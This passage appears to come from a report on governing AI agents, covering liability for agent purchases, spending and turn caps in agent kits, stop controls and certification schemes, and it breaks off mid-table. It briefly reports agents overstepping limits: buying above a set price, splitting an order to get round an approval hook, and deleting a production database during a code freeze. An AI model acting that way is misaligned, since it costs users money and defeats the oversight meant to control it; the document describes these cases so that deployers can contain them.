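The table separates the rule that a company can break from what the regulator adds to it.

| Regulator | Binding rule | Scope | Budget | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | Authorisation; Consumer Duty; senior managers' responsibility | Binding: no regulated activity without authorisation | Suggested: clear limits, with no known figure | Expected: controls that work in real time |
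| CMA | Consumer protection statutes | Expected: consumers control access and autonomy | None | Advised: correct problems quickly |
| Data protection regulators | GDPR and UK equivalent | Binding: only the data needed for a stated purpose | None | Binding if the regulator orders it |
| MAS | Existing financial regulation | Expected, as part of general AI controls | None known | None known |

None of these regulators is known to have set a limit on how much an agent may spend. This is partly because the duties on firms concern results, and a firm can judge better than the FCA which limit suits which customer. However, a firm finds out whether its limit was reasonable only after a customer has lost money.

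### A payment above the customer's limit

A customer tells a personal agent to buy headphones for up to £80, but it buys a pair for £140. The customer's bank, the company that offers the agent and the shop all have some part in the loss, and the legal position of each is different.

Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer will argue that they consented to spend no more than £80. The bank will answer that the customer gave the agent the card details and that the payment looked like any other. It may add that handing over a password was grossly negligent, which can leave the customer with the whole loss.

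The customer's claim against the bank depends largely on where the customer set the limit. The regulations let a customer and a bank agree a spending limit on a card. If the agent had a virtual card capped at £80, the bank should have declined the £140 payment, and the customer would have a strong claim if it went through. If the customer mentioned the £80 limit only in the conversation with the agent, the bank never knew about it, and the claim is much weaker. If the customer approved the £140 on a phone without reading the amount, the customer has almost no claim against the bank.

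These are arguments from general rules, and nobody can be sure how a court would decide. Payment Expert describes consent and liability for payments by agents as unresolved across the industry. Pinsent Masons says it is unclear who is liable when an agent makes a mistake. It also says the rules on strong customer authentication (checking a payer's identity with two independent factors) assume that a person starts each payment. Those rules are a poor fit for an agent that makes 30 small purchases in a day.

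The customer usually has a better claim against the company offering the agent than against the bank. If the company told customers that the agent keeps to their limits, the product did not work as described. A clause in its terms that makes the customer responsible for every purchase, regardless of the instructions they gave the agent, might be unfair and so unenforceable. If the bank supplied the agent, it knew about the £80 limit and has lost its best defence. Under the Consumer Duty, it also has to explain why it let an agent ignore a limit that its own payment system could have enforced.

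The shop did nothing wrong and may insist that it has a contract with the customer, but it is not obvious that it does. With a human agent, the answer would depend on what authority the customer gave or appeared to give. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* notes, however, that AI agents have no legal personality and that it is an open question whether they are "agents" in the legal sense. The customer can usually avoid the question by returning the headphones within 14 days, but would have no similarly easy remedy if the agent had bought shares that then fell in value.

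A business has less protection than a consumer. Only consumers have the right to change their minds about a purchase, and all but the smallest businesses can agree with their bank to give up much of the protection against unauthorised payments. If the purchasing agent orders a chair for EUR 510 when its limit is EUR 500, the supplier will probably hold the company to the order. The company can then try to recover the loss from the agent's vendor if their contract covers it, but a company that built the agent itself must bear the loss.

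## Setting limits on scope, spending and running time in agent platforms

Official texts don't set figures for spending or running time, so the company has to choose its own limits and enter them in the software that runs the agent. Most platforms can enforce such limits, but several of the most useful ones are off by default.

Four products show how much the settings vary. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a software development kit (SDK), a package of code for building agents. LangChain's open-source tools, including LangGraph, are similar but work with models from many developers. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people install on their own computers.

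### Defaults in four platforms

The settings below come mainly from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* and *Subagents in the SDK*, OpenAI's *Running agents*, LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware*, and OpenClaw's documentation. They are current as of early December 2026, except for OpenAI's, which date from February.

A turn is one round in which the model generates tool calls and the software runs them and returns the results to the model. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. A thread is a continuing job or conversation that can span several runs.

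| Platform | Limit | Default | What the deployer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tool permissions | Refuses a call that needs approval and has none | Anything from a short fixed list to near-total approval |
| Anthropic | Turns in a run | No limit | Can set a number |
| Anthropic | Model spending in a run | No limit | Can set an amount in dollars |
| Anthropic | Layers of sub-agents | 3 | Can set another number |
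| Anthropic | Sub-agents running at once | 20 | Can set another number |
| Anthropic | Stop control | Interrupt command in the Python kit's interactive client, not in its single calls | Has to choose the client and build the button |
| OpenAI | Turns in a run | No number in the guide | Can set a number |
| OpenAI | Time for one tool call | Depends on the tool's settings | Can set a timeout |
| LangChain | Tool calls in a run or thread | No limit | Can set a number, for one tool if needed |
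| LangChain | Model calls in a run or thread | No limit | Can set a number |
| LangChain | Steps in a LangGraph run | Limited | Can raise the number |
| OpenClaw | Layers of sub-agents | 5 | Can only lower it |
| OpenClaw | Active sub-agents for each agent | 5 | Can choose from 1 to 20 |
| OpenClaw | Sub-agents running at once | 8 | Can set another number |
| OpenClaw | Running time of a sub-agent | Depends on the configuration | Can set a timeout, such as 900 seconds |

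Anthropic calls a budget "a good default for production agents", but its kit comes without one. Unless the company using the kit sets a budget, its agent may run until the model ends the task. That is probably fine for finding a file but riskier for an open-ended task such as "keep the office stocked".

OpenClaw's limit on layers of sub-agents is the only one in the table that deployers can lower but not raise in the settings. They could still raise it by changing the code, which is open source.

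### Which tools the agent may use

Teaching slides from UT Austin distinguish between what an agent can access and when it must ask for permission. A platform needs settings for both, and the two are easy to confuse.

In Anthropic's kit, every tool call goes through a series of checks, which Anthropic sets out in order:

1. Hooks, which are pieces of the company's own code, can block the call.
2. Deny rules block any call that matches them.
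3. Ask rules send matching calls to someone, or to some code, for a decision.
4. The permission mode approves some calls by itself, depending on the mode.
5. Allow rules approve any call that matches them.
6. A callback, which is another piece of the company's code, decides whatever is left, for example by asking a manager.

The sequence of steps matters because an early approval skips the later checks. Suppose the company writes a callback that asks a manager about every order above EUR 200. A developer then adds the order tool to the "allowed_tools" list. The software now approves all orders at step 5 without asking the manager. The kit warns about this mistake in one of its two programming languages, but the warning doesn't block any orders. The company should put the check in a hook, since hooks run first and can refuse a call in every mode.

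The name "allowed_tools" is also misleading because the list approves tools in advance but does not restrict the agent to them. In the mode that bypasses permissions, an agent with only "Read" on its list can also write files and run commands. Even a custom tool marked "always_ask" may run without approval. Deny rules and hooks still apply in this mode.

The kit has a mode for unattended agents that denies any call that would need approval. The company could combine this mode with an allow list containing the purchasing agent's catalogue search, stock check and order form. It should also remove the tools the agent does not need, because some calls, such as reading files in the working folder, never require approval.

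According to Anthropic, the software enforces these rules whatever the prompt says, which makes them the kind of deterministic limit that Singapore's framework prefers. But a rule covers only actions that the software can detect. For example, a deny rule on a folder stops the agent's file tools from writing there, but it may not stop a script that the agent runs. Blocking the script too requires a sandbox that the operating system enforces.

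### One run of the purchasing agent

Suppose the company builds its purchasing agent with Anthropic's kit and asks it to restock the printer room. A hook holds any order above EUR 200 for a manager. The run has a cap of eight turns and a $2 model budget.

The company's program sends the model the task, its instructions and a description of each tool. The model replies with a request to check the stock. The software checks the permission, runs the tool and returns the result, which completes one turn. It also adds the price of the exchange to its estimate of the run's cost.

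In the next turn, the model calls two catalogue searches at once. The kit can run read-only tools in parallel, but it runs tools that change something one after another.

The model then requests an order for EUR 240 of toner. The hook passes the request to the manager, who refuses. The run continues, and the model receives the refusal as the result of the tool call. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. It might split the order in two, as with the EUR 900 chair, so the hook should add up what the agent has already ordered from the same supplier that day.

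If the model eventually replies without requesting a tool, the run ends normally. The two caps matter only if it keeps going.

The turn cap limits actions only loosely because the model can request several calls in one turn. Eight turns could contain eight orders, or thirty. It is also unclear how to count turns. One version of the documentation counts only turns that use tools, while another version from Anthropic tells developers to add one for the final reply, or the run will end with an error and no answer. Allowing the extra turn is safer and has little downside.

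The budget is also approximate. Anthropic's *Agent SDK reference* warns that the estimated cost can exceed the cap and advises leaving headroom. For example, if a run with a $2.00 cap has cost $1.99 and the next exchange costs $0.15, the run will end at $2.14.

The kit also estimates the cost, usually from a price list included in the installed version. If the provider has raised its prices since then, the actual bill will be higher than the estimate. Anthropic's *Track cost and usage* tells developers not to bill customers or trigger financial decisions from these figures. The spending cap depends on the same estimate, so the company should treat it as a safety cut-off and check the invoices separately.

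### What happens when a run reaches its cap

When the purchasing agent reaches either cap, Anthropic's kit returns an error that names the cap. The error includes the estimated cost, the number of turns and an identifier for resuming the session, but not the agent's final answer, which would normally list what it bought.

When an agent reaches its turn cap, OpenAI's kit raises an exception, which stops the deploying company's program unless the program handles it. The company can instead supply a fallback message, such as a notice that the agent ran out of turns. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported being unable to retrieve the last tool result after hitting the cap, although the agent seemed to have completed some of the work. The developer also reported that retrying produced the same error.

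LangGraph also ends a run with an error when it reaches its step limit, as LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* describes. The limit counts "supersteps", rounds in which several parts of the program may run at once, so the count does not match the number of model calls. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a user, nirgi, found that the agent's unfinished work was lost when the error occurred. The evidence is only two forum posts, but they describe the same problem on different platforms.

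If a limit stops a run partway through, that is a nuisance for a research agent, but a purchasing agent could leave the company with a purchase it has no record of. The order tool should therefore write each order to the company's own database before sending it to the supplier. An employee can then check the database after a capped run instead of reconstructing events from the agent's messages.

LangChain says that its cap on tool calls, by contrast, lets the agent continue by default. If the company allows ten calls to the order tool, the software blocks the eleventh, but the agent can go on searching the catalogue. The company may want this, since the agent can still explain what it did not manage to buy. To end the run, the company needs another cap, such as one on model calls.

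Like a stop control, a cap does not cancel orders that suppliers have already accepted. An order that has been sent but not confirmed when the run ends is harder to deal with, because the software may stop waiting for a reply while the supplier's website goes on to process the order. Tool timeouts cause the same problem, so the company cannot assume that a call that timed out had no effect.

### Sub-agents

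One instruction can lead to many agents running. The purchasing agent might start a sub-agent for each supplier, and each of those might start others to compare individual products. Every model call these agents make costs money.

Anthropic's kit limits how many layers deep sub-agents can be nested and how many can run at once, but not the total number. If 20 run at a time and each takes six minutes, the agent could run 200 sub-agents an hour, or 1,600 in an eight-hour night, without exceeding the limit on simultaneous sub-agents. The software also never blocks a new sub-agent in sessions that use "ultracode", one of its settings for the model's effort.

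The budget limits total spending because Anthropic counts sub-agents' spending towards it. When the money runs out, the software starts no more sub-agents, stops those in the background and ends the run.

Instructions to the model are less dependable than limits. Claude Opus 5 hands work to sub-agents more readily than earlier models did, so in one configuration the kit adds an instruction not to do this unless asked. Anthropic tells developers that this instruction only steers the model and that they should set the limits as well.

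Deployers also need to pay attention to permissions. If the main agent runs in the mode that bypasses permissions, its sub-agents inherit that mode, even though their instructions may be looser. A company that has carefully tested its main agent may know very little about what the sub-agents will do.

### Why a cap on each run does not cap the month

The company's agent handles ten tasks a day on 22 working days, or 220 runs a month, so a budget of $2 per run limits its monthly cost to about $440. That is generous for an agent that buys stationery, given that Anthropic reports an average of $150 to $250 a month for each developer who uses its coding agent in large organisations.

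The calculation assumes that each task takes one run. Suppose a supplier redesigns its website, and the agent searches without success until it uses up its budget. The company's scheduler receives an error and retries the task up to three times. Each retry is a new call to the kit with a new $2 budget.

Suppose also that a developer wanted faster results and wrote a program that starts a separate call for each of five suppliers, alongside the main call. The kit counts its own sub-agents towards the main agent's budget, but it does not link these separate calls, so each attempt now has six budgets.

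| Situation | Calls in a month | Highest model cost |
|---|---|---|
| One call for each task | 220 | $440 |
| Every call fails and the scheduler retries three times | 880 | $1,760 |
| Each attempt also starts five separate supplier calls | 5,280 | $10,560 |

Apart from the small overshoot, no call has exceeded its cap. If the overshoot averages ten cents per call, it adds another $528. Somebody would presumably notice before the end of the month, but a single day of this costs up to $480, which is more than the whole month's plan.

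In Anthropic's kit, a spending or turn limit may not cover a whole session. Money spent earlier in a session does not count against the budget of the call that resumes it, and a command that clears the conversation restarts the budget. Anthropic says that if a message is waiting in the queue when the agent reaches its turn limit, the software begins a new turn for that message and restarts the count.

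LangChain's counters can cover a whole thread, carrying over from one run to the next. They would catch the retries if the scheduler continued the same thread, but not if it opened a new one each time.

To cap monthly spending, the company needs a counter outside the individual runs, such as a ledger that starts each month at $440. Before each call, the scheduler reserves $2 from the ledger. If less than $2 is left, the call does not start. When the call ends, the scheduler replaces the reservation with the estimated cost.

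The reservation is necessary because calls can start at the same time. If $6 is left and five $2 supplier calls each check the balance before any money is deducted, all five could start, committing $10. If each call must reserve its $2 first, only three can start. To cover the overshoot, the company might reserve $2.20 for each call.

The kit's total for a resumed session includes what the session spent earlier, so a company that adds up the totals in its ledger will count some spending twice. If a session crashes, the final report may wrongly show a cost of zero, so the company should leave the full reservation in place until it has checked the bill.

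### Why a cap on model cost does not limit purchases

The $2 budget covers what the company pays for the model, not what the agent buys. Ordering EUR 500 of chairs takes much the same tool call as ordering EUR 5 of pencils, and the model costs about the same for both.

Suppose each order uses $0.03 worth of the model. An agent could then place 66 orders in one run without exceeding a $2 model budget. At EUR 500 each, those orders would total EUR 33,000, well over the company's limit of EUR 20,000 a month. Lowering the model budget to $1 would still allow 33 orders totaling EUR 16,500, and it would stop some legitimate runs before they finished.

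A cap on calls to the order tool comes closer to controlling spending. If the agent can place at most ten orders per run, it can spend at most EUR 5,000 each time. But four runs at that limit would use up the monthly budget, and the agent makes ten runs a day.

The EUR 20,000 limit therefore has to be in the order tool or the payment system, because every order passes through there, regardless of which run it came from. As with the ledger for the model, the system should reserve the money before it sends the order. Otherwise two orders of EUR 500 could both go through when only EUR 600 is left. The agent must not be able to change the total or reset it by restarting.

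Retries can also cause duplicate purchases. Suppose the agent orders a EUR 450 printer in its last turn and then hits the cap. The scheduler records an error and runs the task again, but the new run has no record of the first order. After three retries the company could own four printers, for EUR 1,800, with every order below EUR 500. The company can prevent this, as payment software has long done, by giving each request a number before any run starts and having the order tool refuse a second order with the same number.

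An advertised "budget" may limit dollars of model use, tokens (the pieces of text by which providers charge), tool calls or purchases, so it is worth asking the vendor which it covers. Limits on the first three do little to control purchases.

### What a stop control has to reach

The immediate halt that the security agencies want has to reach the agent's process, its sub-agents, its queued jobs and its credentials.

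In the Python version of Anthropic's agent kit, a developer can interrupt a running agent through the interactive client but not through the simpler function for single calls. The choice between them therefore determines whether the company will have this stop control, although it looks like a matter of convenience when the developer starts work.

Sub-agents in Anthropic's kit run in the background by default, and the client has one command for interrupting the main agent and another for stopping a background task. A stop procedure should use both commands and then check that nothing is still running.

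Queued jobs are easy to forget. If an employee kills the process, the scheduler may treat this as a crash and restart the task a minute later. The employee has to pause the scheduler and empty the queue first.

The agent's credentials matter most when money is involved. Once the payment system has cancelled them, any overlooked process or sub-agent can keep running but cannot buy anything. Cancelling credentials also works when the agent runs on someone else's computers. OpenAI offers a kit that runs in the company's own application and a service that runs the agent for the company. With the service, closing a program in the office may not stop the agent, but the company can still cancel the access it granted to its own systems.

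For the purchasing agent, a sensible order would be:

1. Cancel the agent's access to the order tool and the payment system.
2. Pause the scheduler and clear the queue.
3. Interrupt the run and stop its background tasks.
4. End the process if anything is still active.
5. Compare the company's record of orders with the suppliers' and cancel what nobody wanted.

This sequence protects money first. If an agent were leaking data, the company might start by cutting its network connection. For the ranking agent, it would start by blocking outgoing email, so that no more applicants receive rejections while someone looks for the right process.

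### Caps, alerts and advice

Product pages often use "controls" or "guardrails" to describe enforced caps, alerts and suggested practices alike. An enforced cap automatically blocks an action or ends a run. An alert notifies a person that something has happened, but the agent keeps running. A suggested practice has no effect until a developer implements it.

Anthropic's kit contains enforced caps, alerts and advice. The $2 budget is an enforced cap once the company has set it. The warning about a bypassed callback is an alert. The recommendation to set a budget in production is only advice, and the instruction to Opus 5 not to delegate is, in effect, also advice.

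An alert can be enough for slow problems. If model costs rise by 5% a week, an email to the finance department will do. But an alert is not enough for an agent that can place 66 orders before anyone opens the email. A deployer that has to show a customer or an auditor how it limits an agent should state what the software does when the agent reaches each limit, and who is notified.

### Who can lift the limits

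The model cannot override an enforced cap, but the deployer usually can. Most of the limits in the table are set in the company's own code or configuration, where a developer can change them in a few seconds. When a LangGraph agent runs out of steps, LangChain advises checking for an infinite loop first, then shows how to raise the limit for complex programs, using 1,000 as the example. A developer in a hurry may raise the limit without checking for a loop.

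The law generally doesn't stop a company from raising its purchasing agent's limits. But if the agent is high-risk, raising a limit set in the vendor's instructions would breach the EU AI Act once the Act's duties for deployers apply.

Companies can stop their own staff from overriding the limits. A developer using Anthropic's kit can switch off user and project settings files, but policies that administrators have installed on the machine still load. An organisation can also require approval for certain connections to outside services, and the software then prompts for approval even in the mode that bypasses permissions. On Linux and macOS, the kit will not start in that mode with full administrator rights unless it is in a recognised sandbox.

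The monthly limit on purchases needs the same protection. If the developer who maintains the agent can also edit it in the payment system, one careless change removes both limits. It would be better for the finance department to control that setting.

### What the model providers require

A company that builds an agent on a commercial model agrees by contract to the provider's usage policy. These policies restrict what the agent may be used for but leave its budget and running time to the customer.

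The purchasing agent should have little trouble with them, but the ranking agent needs more care. OpenAI's usage policies (October 2025 version) forbid automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, without human review. An agent that rejected 2,950 applicants by itself would very probably break that rule, but one that only proposed a ranking might not, provided that recruiters really reviewed it.

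Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, treats hiring tools as a high-risk use. A qualified professional must review the output before it becomes final, and the deployer must disclose that it uses AI. Anthropic said these extra requirements apply to consumer-facing uses, not to dealings between businesses. It is unclear whether a hiring tool used on job applicants counts as consumer-facing. A company would be unwise to assume that it doesn't, especially as the EU AI Act will require the company to inform applicants anyway. Providers revise these policies fairly often, so the company should check the current wording before launch and again when it changes models.

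LangGraph and OpenClaw have permissive open-source licences with no comparable rules, but deployers are usually still bound by the terms of the model they use.

Providers can enforce their policies by restricting, suspending or ending a customer's access. This can be quicker than any regulator's procedure, and it may happen at a bad time. If the provider cuts off the ranking agent after 1,400 rejection emails, the model stops, but the company still has to clear its own email queue and revoke the agent's calendar access. The company should therefore also test its stop procedure for a sudden loss of the model.

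## Showing compliance through standards, certificates and contracts

A company that has set its agent's limits in software may have to prove that they are in place to people who cannot see the settings. A customer may want proof before signing a contract, and an insurer may want it before covering the agent's mistakes. Both may accept a certificate or an audit report based on a published standard. The law rarely requires an ordinary company to have one, but a company without one may lose the contract or pay more for insurance.

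### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

The simplest way to make a certificate mandatory is to require it in a contract. Suppose a hospital group buys furniture from a company that uses AI agents, and the contract requires the company to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for all three years. If the certificate lapses in the eighth month, the company is in breach, even if its agents have worked perfectly.

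An auditor can refuse a certificate but cannot impose a fine, and the body that issued a certificate can withdraw it. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), the standard for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, includes procedures for suspension and withdrawal.

Insurers could become as demanding as customers, but the market is young. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of insurers' exposure to agents is "silent coverage" in cyber and liability policies that were not priced with agents in mind. Insurers are now starting to write exclusions, so a deployer should check its renewal terms to see whether it is still covered. The report proposes that insurers consider which standards a customer has passed an audit against, and that reinsurers encourage insurers to make some standards a minimum requirement where that makes sense. The lead author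 also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certificates and insurance for agents.

An insurer may pay less or refuse a claim, depending on the policy and national law, if an agent's settings don't match what the company stated on its application. Suppose the company states that a manager approves every order above EUR 200. A developer later pre-approves the order tool, and the agent buys 40 unwanted chairs without the manager's approval. Whoever fills in the application should check the settings first and tell the insurer if they change.

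### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system for AI, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures. The 2023 text is still current. It became a European standard in 2026, according to a Slovenian catalogue entry, SIST's *Information technology* (2026).

A company that wants the certificate must meet Clauses 4 to 10 in full. It has more freedom with Annex A, which *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes as 38 controls under nine objectives. The consultancy page RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List* explains that companies select the controls that fit their risks and justify any exclusions in a Statement of Applicability. The main documents might look like this:

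| What the company produces | Possible content for its two agents |
|---|---|
| Scope of the management system | Both agents, or only those in one department |
| AI policy | Who may put an agent to work, and for what |
| Risk assessment and treatment plan | The risk of overspending, with the EUR 500 and EUR 20,000 caps as the response |
| Statement of Applicability | Which of the 38 controls apply, and why the others do not |
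| Impact assessment | What a wrong ranking does to a job applicant |
| Internal audit and management review | Whether anyone raised a cap without permission |

An outside certification body checks these documents and then looks for evidence that staff follow them. For the spending cap, it might ask for the payment system's settings and a record of who has changed them. Certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

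The auditor judges the process. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that the certificate does not attest that any particular system is "safe, lawful or fair". It also finds only one point in the standard that is specifically useful for agents, the requirement that companies take a system's "degree of autonomy" into account.

The certificate also gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, because 42001 is not a harmonised standard, even with "EN" in front of the number. Nannini and colleagues argue that it could not serve as one, since it deals with risk to the organisation, while the EU's draft standard on quality management deals with risk to people outside the organisation. This slightly overstates the difference, because 42001 does require an impact assessment for systems that could seriously affect individuals. But a company could complete that assessment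 for its ranking agent and still fall well short of the Act's requirements.

### OWASP's list has no certificate

OWASP is a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP (2025) released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on 9 December 2025, and the current edition is labelled 2026. More than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed, according to OWASP. The ten risks are:

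- hijacking of an agent's goals
- misuse of tools
- abuse of identity and privileges
- compromised components from suppliers
- unexpected code execution
- poisoned memory
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
- people's misplaced trust in agents
- rogue agents

Each entry in the OWASP list comes with countermeasures, but none is mandatory, because nobody issues a certificate for the list. A vendor that calls its product "OWASP compliant" is giving its own opinion. A customer can get more from the list by asking the vendor what it does about each risk and how it has tested those measures.

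*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by the security vendor Cycode, links OWASP's list to real failures. In one, a coding agent deleted a production database during an explicit code freeze.

### AIUC-1 tests the agent itself

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a certifiable standard for agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser describes it as a framework for agent vendors, so a deployer will usually receive a certificate from its vendor. A company that built a purchasing agent for its own use has little reason to obtain one unless a customer or insurer asks.

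The vendor gives an accredited auditor evidence about its controls. One such auditor, the British Standards Institution (BSI), sells the audit and says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that it assesses governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The vendor then receives a full audit report and a badge for its website, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which holds the certificate. Customers should ask for the report, because the badge doesn't show any test results.

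AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls beneath them, according to a consultancy's listing on AWS. The January 2026 version in LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* has 49 requirements, and its numbering skips E007 and E014, which probably explains the difference. All seven requirements on data and privacy are mandatory, according to Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1*, a newsletter article that supports the standard. One of them, A003, restricts an agent's data access to what its task needs, so certification requires least privilege for data.

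LatticeFlow AI paraphrases three other requirements that concern the agent's actions. B006 limits access and actions to those "consistent with operational context and declared objectives". D003 requires safeguards against tool calls that are unauthorised or go "beyond their intended scope", and D004 requires outside testing of those calls at least every three months.

In AIUC-1, C009 comes closest to a stop control. It calls for "human intervention capabilities" to deal with harmful or erroneous outputs promptly, without defining "promptly" in seconds. An unofficial site, Open Cybersecurity, describes these as pause, stop and redirect controls for the end user. Those would suit a chat agent, but a purchasing agent that runs overnight may have no end user watching, so its operator needs a stop control too. Because half of AIUC-1's controls are optional, a customer should ask whether the auditor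 tested a stop control.

### Who sets the numbers

HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies security programmes, particularly in healthcare, has one of the few certifiable requirements on consumption. It requires a system to limit both the "total number" and the "rate" of calls a user can make to an AI model in a given period.

| Document | Scope | Budget | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Use in line with the system's intended purpose | None | Monitoring, but no specific stop control |
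| OWASP list | Minimum tools and permissions | Ceilings on cost, call rate or tokens | Kill switches and withdrawal of credentials |
| AIUC-1 | Only the data the task needs; only authorised tool calls | No spending cap | Human intervention |
| HITRUST requirement | None | Number and rate of model calls | None |

None of these entries specifies a value, so the deployer or its vendor chooses every number. HITRUST's entry is meant to prevent denial-of-service attacks and make it harder for attackers to experiment. A limit of 10,000 calls an hour might do both but still let a malfunctioning purchasing agent run up a large bill.

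AIUC-1 may require slightly more than the table suggests. *AIUC-1 Reliability Controls*, a policy template from the software vendor Aguardic, treats excessive tool-call rates as part of D003 and blocks consequential actions that lack human approval. This is one vendor's reading, and an auditor might accept less.

The OWASP list covers all three kinds of limit, but it is the only document in the table that nobody can be certified against. A customer that wants a budget limit therefore has to write one into the contract, whichever certificate the vendor holds.

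### What a certificate does not prove

A certificate does not show that an agent's limits are strict. Under B006, for example, the declared objectives determine which actions are acceptable, so a ranking agent might pass with access to salary records if the vendor describes its purpose loosely.

A certificate also may not cover every agent in use. KPMG (2026) announced in August that it was the first Big Four firm with AIUC-1 certification, after more than 900 technical tests. The certificate covers one platform, aIQ Capture, so clients learn nothing from those tests about other KPMG agents. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which of its agents to submit. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has a similar gap, because the company defines the scope of its own management system.

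An audit may also no longer cover an agent once the company changes it. Suppose the vendor's certification covered the ranking agent with access only to CVs, and the company then connects it to email to send rejections. The auditor has not examined the agent's ability to send rejections, which is the function most likely to harm applicants.

Model updates are harder to deal with because the customer may not notice them. AIUC retests certified agents quarterly, so a vendor that replaces the model the day after a test could run the new one for about three months before AIUC tests it. Surveillance audits under ISO/IEC 42001 are annual, which leaves a longer gap, and the auditor may not test the agent's behaviour at all. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete without help doubles roughly every four months. If that continued for the three years of an ISO certificate,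 agents could handle tasks about 500 times longer by the end, and few risk assessments would stay accurate through a change of that size.

Insurance may not fill the gap either. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of upstream model providers, because three providers account for over 80% of deployments and one defect could produce thousands of claims at once. If a faulty model update made the purchasing agent order the wrong goods, the company's policy might exclude the loss.

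### Paying the body that writes the test

The main argument for private certification is speed. The EU's harmonised standards are late and NIST's overlays for agents are still plans, but a vendor can have its agent tested against AIUC-1 now. Private certification also has a precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Trout and colleagues want similarly prescriptive standards for agents. The comparison is imperfect because a lamp changes little after it leaves the factory, while an agent may get a new model every few months. Quarterly testing partly addresses this.

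The objection to AIUC is that it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, which collected fees from the companies they rated. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified bad agents.

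That reply is only partly convincing. It applies only to certified vendors that also buy AIUC's insurance, and only to the share of losses that AIUC bears itself. A vendor that buys only the certificate pays AIUC a fee without exposing it to a claim. A customer could reasonably ask whether the vendor is also insured through AIUC, and for how much.

ISO/IEC 42001 separates these roles better. ISO and IEC write the standard, other organisations audit companies against it, and accreditation bodies supervise the auditors. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that wants repeat business has some reason to be lenient. Zeltser sees the same problem in SOC 2, a long-established audit of service companies' general controls, where promises of "fast and easy" reports have damaged credibility.

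The AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2, and AIUC launched a combined assurance in October, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The AICPA is an established institution, but both organisations have an interest in selling the product. The UK government has been exploring how to support the quality of third-party assurance since DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

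It is hard to tell how widely companies have adopted AIUC-1, because most of the news comes from certificate holders. For example, the accounting software company BlackLine said in November that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to qualify (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*), but being first in such a narrow category is little evidence of demand.

### What to ask for in the contract

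A clause that requires the vendor to "hold AIUC-1 or equivalent" leaves most of these gaps open. For the ranking agent, the company could instead require the vendor to:

- name the agent, tools, model version and data flows that the auditor examined
- provide the full audit report and the latest quarterly test results
- keep the agent within stated limits, such as 500 applicants per run and no outgoing email without approval
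- give 30 days' notice of a new model, and repeat the tests of those limits before switching

Zeltser recommends asking the vendor for the details in the first item, for the latest retest, and whether it holds ISO/IEC 42001 certification, since AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management around it. The other terms depend on the customer's bargaining power. A small company may not get 30 days' notice from a large vendor, but it can run its own tests on the day the model changes and keep the agent away from live applications until the agent passes.

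## Checking whether limits and human oversight work in practice

Even if a contract requires a manager to approve every large order, the manager may do so without reading the request. Studies from 2026 suggest that most organisations restrict their agents, but that the people who review agents' actions approve many they should refuse.

### What deployers report

None of the 25 organisations, from 11 countries, interviewed for the OECD's *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (September 2026) reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. Many let an agent work alone up to a set point, where a person has to review or approve what comes next. Park (2026) reports in *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황*, a Korean summary of the study, that approval was common before irreversible actions such as payments and data deletion.

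That matches the official guidance, but the sample is small and probably over-represents organisations with good controls. The OECD contacted 74 organisations and 25 agreed to take part. Those with poor controls had little reason to. The 25 include Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which sell agents, and IMDA, which wrote Singapore's framework. The OECD recorded their accounts but did not measure what their agents could do.

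A second set of reports comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which has a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, found that 26 of the 31 organisations that had reported build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 described specific ways of identifying risks from agents. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the agent's tools, memory and connections. Assessing only the purchasing agent's model would leave out the order form and the payment system, where most of the damage would happen.

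The most detailed figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the FCA and published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey, which included the questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents.

| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
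|---|---|
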